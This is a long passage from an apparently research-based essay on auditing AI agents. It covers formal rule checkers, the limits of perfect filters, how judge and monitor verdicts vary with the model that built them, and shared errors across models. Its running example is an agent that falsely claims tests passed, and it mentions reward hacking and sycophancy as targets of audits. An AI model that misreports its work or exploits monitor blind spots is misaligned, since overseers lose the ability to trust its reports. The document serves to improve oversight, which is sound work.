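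The comparison favours TRAC somewhat. The correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could only make labelling mistakes, while the judges also had to interpret an English version of each rule. The judges couldn't use tools, although a model working as an agent today could write a short program to check the order of events. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, and newer models probably do better. Still, an agent's log can easily run to thousands of steps, and it would be odd to pay for a large model to check them unreliably when a few lines of logic can do it perfectly.

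Logic matters less when there is little to keep track of. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same structured facts about an agent's tools to a set of logical rules, a program that adds up risk scores, and a language model. One of the logical rules bars any tool that can both run system commands and reach the network. Each system decided whether to allow an agent's actions in 20 scenarios, and all three got all 20 right. With so few scenarios, each could have an error rate of up to 14%, so the result can't show that they are equally good. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from turning a messy record into clear facts. The logical rules have a further advantage because an auditor can read exactly why they blocked an action, and they will block it again next time.

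In all of these systems, a model judges and labels the claims before a program applies the rule to them. If the labeller is the suspect model or a close relative, it may label certain claims too leniently, and a proof about the rest of the tool won't reveal this. The program that applies the rule can therefore be verified whoever made it, but the auditor still has to test the labeller on cases with known answers and find out where it came from.

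### What no checker can decide

For some policies, no filter can be perfect, even with perfect labels and a perfect specification. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in a finite time, whether an output breaks it.

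Suppose that such a perfect filter exists. To find out whether the policy forbids a particular text, someone can try all possible prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then check whether the filter blocks it. This procedure always finishes, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy. If the policy is undecidable, the filter can't exist. A filter that is wrong about only finitely many texts can't exist either, because adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. Every filter for an undecidable policy must therefore make infinitely many mistakes, and one that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless texts.

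Many policies about what programs do are undecidable. One example is the rule that an agent must not write a program that deletes the user's files. For any program, an agent could write a second one that silently runs the first and then deletes the files if the first ever finishes. A perfect filter for the rule could determine whether the second program is harmful, and therefore whether the first ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

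| What the policy forbids | Can a checker be perfect? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Actions that a monitor can see and stop | Yes |
| Harmful programs, if every program finishes within a time that can be calculated from its text | Yes, by running them |
| Anything, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes in principle, but no general method can build the checker |
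| Harmful programs of any kind | No |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |

The second row is the most useful for auditors. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop the deletion. This works only if the monitor has a complete list of harmful actions and the program cannot bypass it.

The results are also easy to exaggerate. They concern mistakes across all possible texts, most of which no model will ever write, and Amer and colleagues stress that the results set no minimum on how often a filter errs in practice. A filter could misjudge infinitely many texts and still make fewer mistakes in a year than a careful human reviewer.

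The rule about *run* and *claim* is decidable, since a short program can check it against a finished log. But that program would pass an agent whose test file checks nothing. No general procedure can determine whether a test could ever fail, because that depends on what a program does. In practice, an auditor can deliberately break the code and run the agent's tests again. If they still pass, they weren't testing the part the auditor broke.

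A more common obstacle is that nobody has formally defined the behaviour auditors care about, such as the overselling that Transluce's judge looked for or the flattery that Bloom measured. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a vague description can be hard to turn into a formula. An auditor can prove that a tool counts compliments correctly, but a model can flatter people without complimenting them. Developers often train a classifier on examples because they can't write down the rule, which leaves no formal statement to prove.

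Developers can sometimes get around this by replacing a rule about meaning with a rule about actions. In the running example, the software around the agent could hold back its final message until the test server has recorded a run since the last edit. The software wouldn't have to decide whether "everything is green" is a claim, because the rule would apply to every final message. A model, even the one under audit, could write this check and prove that it works. But the agent would have to run the tests even after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment, and it could still lie about the results.

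## How much the verdict depends on which model built the tool

When an audit tool comes without a proof, as most do, an auditor needs to know whether a tool built by a different model would have given different verdicts. The choice of model would hardly matter if every competent model turned a specification into much the same tool, but if the tools varied widely, the same target could pass one audit and fail another.

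Some variation appears even with a single model. A judge may score the same transcript differently on a second reading, and a model asked twice to build a tool may write two different ones. To separate these effects from differences between models, an auditor would have several models each build several tools, and run every tool more than once on the same transcripts.

In this invented example, three models each use the specification about unrun tests to write two prompts for a judge. One judge model applies each of the six prompts twice to the same 1,000 transcripts. The table shows how many transcripts the judge flags.

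| Author of the prompts | First prompt, two runs | Second prompt, two runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38, 42 | 48, 52 | 45 |
| Model B | 60, 64 | 70, 74 | 67 |
| Model C | 82, 86 | 92, 96 | 89 |

Two runs of the same prompt differ by 4 flags, which is a variance of 8 (for two numbers, half the squared difference). The averages for a model's two prompts differ by 10, a variance of 50. Run-to-run noise accounts for 8 ÷ 2 = 4 of that, because each average covers two runs, so the prompts themselves contribute 46. The three models' averages have a variance of 484. Prompts and runs account for 50 ÷ 2 = 25 of this, and the models contribute the other 459. So

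total variance = 459 (model) + 46 (prompt) + 8 (run) = 513

or 89%, 9% and 2%. An auditor who had only Model A's first prompt could run it ten times, get about 40 flags each time, and report the average as accurate to within two. Model C's prompts would have flagged more than twice as many transcripts.

### Running the same tool again

*Tether* (2026) compares a monitor that enforces fixed rules with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which Claude Sonnet 5 judges an agent's actions. The paper notes that Auto Mode can reach different verdicts on the same session.

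Some models score more consistently than others when they judge the same text repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score the same Bloom transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, while GPT-5's scores varied far more, especially on transcripts about self-preservation or unfaithful reasoning. GPT-5's scores varied even more without extended reasoning. Both models date from 2025. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Nearly 45% of the variation in scores came from judges scoring the same answer differently from one run to the next.

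This kind of noise mostly cancels out in a total. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) varied how randomly Qwen3-32B picks its words and found that the model's rate of agreement with the reference answers changed by at most 0.6 percentage points over 3,771 records. An auditor who wants to estimate how common a violation is can therefore tolerate a judge whose verdicts vary between runs. Anyone who plans to act on a single flag should run the judge on that transcript several times.

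Even a judge that always repeats its verdict may give a different reason each time. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models write performance reviews and career statements for invented employees. The same models then judged all the texts against a list of yes-or-no questions, 90 times each, at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model as repeatable as possible. On average, more than 99% of repeated verdicts agreed. Shergadwala also grouped the judges' written reasons by similarity and measured what share fell into the largest group:

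| What the judge had to decide | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Whether the review contains a particular phrase | 99% |
| Whether the headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Whether the career statement feels action-oriented | 35% |
| Whether the review is within 200 words | 19% |

For the word limit, the judges kept giving the same verdict while citing different word counts.

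Different reasons for the same verdict are sometimes acceptable. Counts of 185 and 192 both support the verdict that a text is under 200 words, and a reader can fairly cite different verbs to show that a statement is action-oriented. Shergadwala's grouping also treated counts as close as 155 and 156 as different reasons. But a text has only one word count, so most of the different counts were wrong, and the study did not check whether the verdicts were right. If a judge flags a transcript 90 times for a false claim about tests but cites a different message each time, the auditor has little to show the developer.

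Shergadwala's judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all released in 2024 and 2025. A current model that can run programs could easily count words, so the 19% is probably out of date. The finding that verdicts can be much more stable than reasons may well still hold for vaguer questions.

### Asking for a new tool

There is less evidence about how much tools differ when the same model builds them twice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned customer-service policies into rules that block an agent's forbidden actions. A fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, extracted rules from the same policies twice. One extraction led to 10 rules for an airline and 5 for a shop, and the other led to 8 and 4, even though the system used majority votes over repeated samples to make extraction more stable. Yu and colleagues used only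 the larger sets in their main evaluation, so the effect on verdicts is unknown.

A much stronger model produced 15 rules from the airline policy, one of which was unusable. Agents completed 46.4% of their tasks under its rules and 47.6% under the small model's ten rules, a difference well within the range expected by chance. But two sets of rules can lead to the same completion rate and still block different actions.

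*Policy-as-Prompt* found much larger differences between models. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) gave four models the design documents of two real business applications and asked them to extract the security rules. They then checked what share of the rules on a list by security engineers each model had found:

| Model | Human resources application | Security team's application |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 53.3% | 19.4% |
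| GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama 405B | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 2.8% |

A filter built from Claude's list would have lacked more than 95% of the engineers' rules. Models also differed in how well they applied a finished set of rules. GPT-4o sorted 73% of the human resources requests correctly, while Gemma 1B sorted 40% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

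All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would surely find more of the rules. Kholkar and Ahuja also put more effort into prompts for OpenAI's models, which may explain part of the gap. They averaged their figures over several runs but don't report how much the runs differed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the choice of model and how much to chance.

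Bloom generates new scenarios for each audit, so the model that writes them is part of the tool. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, all from 2025, write questions to test a target for political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more Democratic-leaning questions than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote more conservative-leaning ones. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how the questions affected a target's score, but a target that shows bias only when the user sounds partisan would probably appear less biased on GPT-5's questions.

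Another experiment compared four models in the role of the user. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three planted quirks, all four models ran the same scenarios, and Opus 4.1 judged the results. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the quirky model scored only one point higher than the ordinary model on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher when the other three models ran them. An auditor who used only GPT-5 might have missed the quirk. Opus 4.1 separated the quirky models from the ordinary ones best, but writing the scenarios may have given it an advantage.

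Newer models show similar differences. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, Bloom's companion tool, to look for reward hacking, which here means cheating on coding tasks that can't be done honestly. Either GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5 ran the audit, and a panel of three other models scored the conversations from 1 to 10. In some audits, the auditing model also received an open-source codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target taking a related test, along with that test's abstract. Each score is an average over about 20 conversations:

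| Model running the audit | Extra material | Score for Grok 4.5 | Score for DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codebase | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codebase | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | Transcripts | 9.1 | 7.0 |

Without extra material, switching the auditing model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok 4.5 more than doubled both targets' scores. With the codebase, the difference between the two auditing models almost disappeared. Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, so a reader could conclude that it hardly ever cheats or that it cheats flagrantly. Most of the increase in the last two rows came from the abstract, which seems to have given the auditing model better ideas for provoking the behaviour. A higher score may therefore result from stronger provocation, and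 isn't necessarily a better estimate of how the target behaves in ordinary use.

### Changing the judge

Several studies keep the instructions fixed and change only the judge that applies them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divided the variance much as in the invented example. Three judges rated the safety of 141 responses from late-2025 models, using five prompt wordings and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges over particular responses added another 16.7%. Reruns and prompt wording each contributed less than 0.5%.

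Other studies report very different percentages. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark result that relies on one judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), it accounts for only 8.7%, which is still seven times the share due to the prompting strategy. The gap arises mainly because the 8.7% is a share of the variance in individual scores, which also vary with the quality of the answers. Averaging over many answers shrinks those differences and the run-to-run noise, but it doesn't shrink a judge's tendency to be strict or lenient.

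Collecting more transcripts can therefore make an auditor overconfident. Messing simulated this with judges' verdicts on Chatbot Arena conversations. Confidence intervals that didn't account for the choice of judge and prompt were reasonably reliable with 100 conversations. With 2,000, they contained the right answer only 78% of the time instead of the intended 95%, because they had narrowed around one judge's verdicts.

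### What a published score describes

An audit score depends on the specification, models and configuration used to measure the target. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise researchers to cite any Bloom score with its "seed", the file that records the behaviour description, choice of models and other settings. These settings can matter a lot. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks in their system, it produced 14 rules instead of 8 from the same pool of candidate rules for the airline, and 8 of the 14 could never work.

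Using the same tool on every target makes comparisons fairer, but the gap between targets can still depend on which model runs the audit. Slater and colleagues also measured sycophancy, defined here as whether the target supports a bad code change under pressure from the user. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored a little over two points higher than Grok 4.5 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the audit, and five points higher when Grok 4.5 ran it. A fixed correction for a strict or lenient auditing model couldn't reconcile those results, because it would shift both targets' scores equally.

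Rankings can also change with the evaluating model's level of reasoning effort. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when asked to choose between options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased at every level tested, but the order of the other three changed considerably. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased is therefore much safer than any claim about which model came second.

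Slater and colleagues suggest trying several auditing models in a pilot study. This needn't be very expensive. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error of the safety rating, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Running every combination eight times would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only about another 5%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore add a second model before repeating runs with the first.

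### Freezing the tool

A developer could reply that most of this variation is avoidable. An auditor can generate a tool once, publish it and keep using that version. Everyone who runs it on the same logs then gets the same result, and critics can read the code and point out mistakes. Freezing the tool also makes its error rates worth measuring, because the sensitivity and specificity from a known-answer test still apply a month later if the new transcripts are similar to those in the test.

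But a frozen tool also repeats its mistakes. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python programs that grade answers, then selected between 8 and 21 of them for each of five datasets. The programs' combined verdicts matched the reference labels 78% of the time on average, and rerunning the programs will repeat nearly all of the errors in the other 22%. *Tether*'s fixed rules have a similar weakness, because a monitor that records only a program's requests to the operating system can't distinguish an agent that opened a protected file on purpose from one that opened it by chance during a broad search.

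Freezing a tool also preserves any luck in how it was generated. In the invented example, Model A's first prompt would be just as repeatable as Model C's second, and a reader who saw only one of them would not know that one flags more than twice as many transcripts as the other. A developer could exploit this by generating several tools and freezing the most lenient. With the variances in the example, picking the most lenient of ten prompts by the same model would lower the expected count by about ten flags per 1,000 transcripts. The developer can rule this out by committing in advance to the specification, model and settings, and publishing every tool that results.

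An auditor using a prompted judge would need to freeze the model as well as the prompt, because the company that hosts the model may update or retire it. This would require a model with downloadable weights, or at least a fixed version that will remain available.

Freezing is still worth doing, but it can't tell auditors how different the result would have been with another model's tool.

### An experiment for code-based monitors

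Most of the evidence so far concerns judges and simulated conversations. The choice of model may matter less when the tool is a program. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote access-control policies, which are programs that decide who may do what in a computer system. The policies' decisions agreed with model-written tests at rates that varied by less than five percentage points between pairs of models, but ranged from about 76% to over 99% depending on the policy language. Policies with similar agreement rates could still make different mistakes.

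Models that write data-analysis code seem to vary more. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave one analysis task to six models from three companies, and the results differed between models and between runs with the same settings. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI agents the same data and hypothesis, and they reached sharply different conclusions. The choice of model added to the spread in two of three datasets. Analysing a dataset involves more choices than searching a log for a test run, so these results may overstate how much the choice of model matters for monitors.

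A fairly cheap experiment could settle how much the verdict depends on which model built the tool. Ten models from different developers would each write ten programs from the specification about unrun tests, with the same instructions and settings. The researchers would freeze all 100 programs and run them on the same hand-labelled transcripts from several agents, a few hundred with real violations and a few hundred without. Since each program gives the same verdicts on every run, the variance would come only from differences between models and between programs by the same model. The researchers should calculate it separately for sensitivity and specificity, because two programs can flag the same number of transcripts while one catches many more violations.

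The number of models matters more than the number of programs. With only three models, as in the invented example, the true spread between them could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. With ten, the range would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If each program costs less than 50 cents, as the search-grading programs did, writing all 100 would cost under $50, and labelling the transcripts would account for nearly all the expense. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a vaguer specification and with different settings, since Slater and colleagues found that changing the settings can almost eliminate the difference between models.

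If programs written by the same model differ as much as programs written by different models, an auditor can pick any competent model, have it write several programs, and look at where they disagree. If programs written by different models differ much more, an auditor shouldn't publish a flag rate from one model's program without showing what other models' programs found on the same transcripts.

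## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Comparing the results of audit tools built by different models cannot reveal violations that all the tools miss. The number of these violations depends on whether different models make the same mistakes, a question researchers first asked about human programmers.

### Twenty-seven students and 48 agent-written programs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more, where its answers were compared with those of a reference program. The versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes had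 been independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The study used 69 configurations, combining 23 models, running in five coding agents, with each of three programming languages. Each configuration produced one program, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. On the million further cases, 27 of those 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

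Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because one very faulty program raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 joint failures, compared with five expected if they failed independently.

Those 419 inputs come from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the one needed to contain them. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake. These programs came from several agents and were written in all three languages.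 The entry tests were unlikely to catch them, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The published totals also make it possible to sort the groups by what they contain:

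| The group of three contains | Groups | Failures per group |
|---|---|---|
| At least two programs that never fail | 10,296 | 0 |
| Fewer than two such programs, but no shared faults | 1,548 | 0 |
| At least two programs with the circle mistake | 5,406 | 419 |
| Two programs that share a smaller fault | 46 | about 10 |

Most of the groups with no failures got that result because two of their members had no failures. Much of the drop in average failures comes from outvoting the single worst program. Without that program, single programs would have averaged only about 173 failures. Every program from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the entry tests had no failures, so anyone who had known to choose Codex wouldn't have needed a vote.

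Investigating the disagreements would have worked much better than voting. The vote goes wrong in all 5,406 groups where at least two programs share the circle mistake, but in 4,590 of them the third program gives a different answer on every one of the 419 inputs. Someone who investigated each disagreement would miss the mistake only in the other 816 groups, where all three programs have it.

All of this evidence comes from one famous specification. Training data may well have included discussions of its pitfalls, which could have made the models' programs unusually good.

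### How much a vote gains

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened theirs. They then measured how much a majority vote among the remaining programs improved reliability, defined as the chance of passing every test for a problem.

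A raw improvement is hard to interpret, because good programs leave little to improve. Nogueira and colleagues therefore divide it by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Suppose that single programs solve 80% of problems, a vote of three solves 84%, and a vote of three would solve 90% if failures were independent. The vote has then gained 4 points out of a possible 10, so its effectiveness is 0.4. The actual figure across all groups of three was 0.43. Reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. Effectiveness depended mostly on whether the programs came from different models:

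| What the three programs may share | Effectiveness if it is the same | Effectiveness if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

An auditor who asks one model for three programs, wording each prompt differently, gets little protection. Some pairs of models did much better than average. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.59, while the models whose failures overlapped most gained very little. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) also reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task.

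No combination beat the best single model, though. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and its strongest pairing reached 0.97. A vote can lower a good program's reliability to that of its partners, so it makes sense to find the best model available before paying for several.

The 0.43 reflects test difficulty as well as shared misunderstandings. The calculation of what independence would give treats every test as equally hard, so hard tests also lower the score, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests they would. The cause doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a vote, but it does matter to someone trying to improve the vote, because choosing different models won't make a hard test easier.

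Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their overlap score, which is zero when failures are independent, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which may account for most of the rise. Their manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs is more persuasive, and suggests that two tools can disagree about individual cases and still share a misunderstanding. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most failed because they relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout.

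### Wrong answers that match

Judges and classifiers give verdicts instead of running an algorithm, and the largest studies of shared errors in verdicts use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a question wrongly. In one dataset of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

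Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, since people and models alike usually pick one wrong option more often than the others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors, as did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Goel and colleagues subtract this expected agreement and divide by the most that could remain:

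similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

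Faulty answer keys might explain some of this trend. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, good models will all choose the right one and be marked as making the same mistake. As a model makes fewer real errors, these questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Both studies cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish that the trend has continued.

Shared mistakes distort the scores that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, so this judge passed any wrong answer it would have given itself. It overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether free-text answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B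 and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company than the target doesn't guarantee that their mistakes differ.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

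Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined how shared errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

Kohli measures the panel with a standard formula from survey sampling. If *k* judges have errors with the same variance, and any two of them have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

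(variance of one judge ÷ *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For *n* independent judges, it would be the variance of one judge divided by *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the actual panel:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes, the figure Kohli reports. Adding more judges like these would never bring the panel above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

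| Average correlation between judges' errors | Effective votes from nine judges | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None |
| 0.06 | 6.1 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The 0.06 in the table remained after Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. If the judges had shared only this kind of difficulty, they would have been worth about six votes. The remaining loss comes from something else the models share, perhaps including kinds of difficulty that people don't experience.

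The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with weights based on the correct labels.

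Unanimous agreement was also much weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 0.60. Nogueira and colleagues did find a benefit from mixing models, but they compared different models with repeated programs from one model, whereas Kohli compared different models from one company with models from several. Both results are consistent with a second model adding something and its maker being a poor guide to how much, so an auditor has to measure the overlap.

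Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' labels. This somewhat overstates how independent people's labels are, because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool of a hundred, which removes the effect of any habits that particular annotators share.

### When agreement means little

An auditor who has no correct labels might use agreement among answers instead. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether this works, using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a student drew 50 answers from the model and counted how many matched the most common one.

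Agreement correlated loosely with correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of question. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions, but its consistency was the least informative about correctness. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to reason step by step, the figure was 28%.

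Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study why a model's runs agree on wrong answers. They used some of the runs to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer to a question, then predicted how much its other runs would agree if only those frequencies mattered. On the science questions, the frequencies accounted for 81 to 93% of the agreement behind GPT-4.1's wrong majorities. For five newer open models, they accounted for practically all of it. More samples from the same model therefore mostly reproduce the same errors. If a judge model consistently misjudges a style of excuse, an auditor can't correct the error by rerunning it.

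A second model might not share the preference. Ding checked this on 46 of the science questions with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected from their separate answering habits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the twelve questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. The numbers are small and a few questions seem to have faulty answer keys, but the results suggest that 2026 models from different companies can make the same confident errors.

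### Tests that share the code's mistakes

A model that writes a program to search transcripts will often write its tests too. If the program doesn't search for a phrase an agent might use, such as "everything is green", the tests may also omit it, and the program will pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect. They had five models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept only those with faults that were not easy to find. Each model then wrote tests both in a new session, where it saw only the task description, and in the same conversation as the faulty code. A test counted as finding the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the description alone found about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code found about 14%.

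Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap. The tests in both conditions ran nearly every line of the code, and they often ran the faulty code without detecting the fault. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the model copies the code's behaviour into its expected results, so the test passes only if the code gives the wrong answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that, when models write tests from buggy code, the share of code the tests run is only weakly related to whether they catch the bug. Using better models may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most effective tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from buggy code.

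A new session removes the influence of the code, but not a mistake that comes from the task description. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined tasks that contain a false premise. Models tended to write tests that also assumed the premise and missed the cases that would have exposed it. Even when a correct program was among 64 candidates, the tests often failed to pick it out. Checks that didn't depend on the premise recovered part of the loss.

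Other evidence suggests that models aren't especially bad at finding the kinds of mistakes that models make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that model-written solutions passed model-written tests too easily, but that such tests missed an even larger share of the bugs in human-written programs. The models' bugs clustered in a few types, which the tests were comparatively good at finding, while human bugs were more varied. On this evidence, the tests are weak in general, and human-written programs need better ones just as much.

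Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value. Ma and colleagues apply the formula for effective votes to tests and derive an approximate ceiling on the chance of finding a fault, 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ). Here *p* is the chance that one test finds the fault, and ρ is the correlation between tests. If each test has a 5% chance and the correlation is 0.1, the ceiling is about 40%, however many tests the model writes.

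Models can also write better tests than people. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python software, while existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favours the models because they received relevant context from the project and wrote their tests for the study, whereas the people had written general-purpose tests. Still, it shows that a model can be a useful tester when it has good information about what the code should do.

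None of these experiments directly compares tests written by the model that wrote the code with tests written by a different model under the same conditions. An auditor's safest gain therefore comes from the simple step in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment of having a model write the tests from the specification before it has seen the tool. Using a different model is sensible too, but nobody has shown how much it adds.

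### From contest problems to audits

Programming contests have precise rules and one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independent mistakes, because real software adds vague requirements that several makers can misread in the same way. Audit instructions are certainly vaguer than contest problems. But the researchers chose problems hard enough to produce plenty of failures, and a program that searches a log for test runs is much simpler. Its likely faults are missing phrases and unfamiliar commands, and two models might differ more in the phrases they list than in how they handle geometry, though nobody seems to have measured this.

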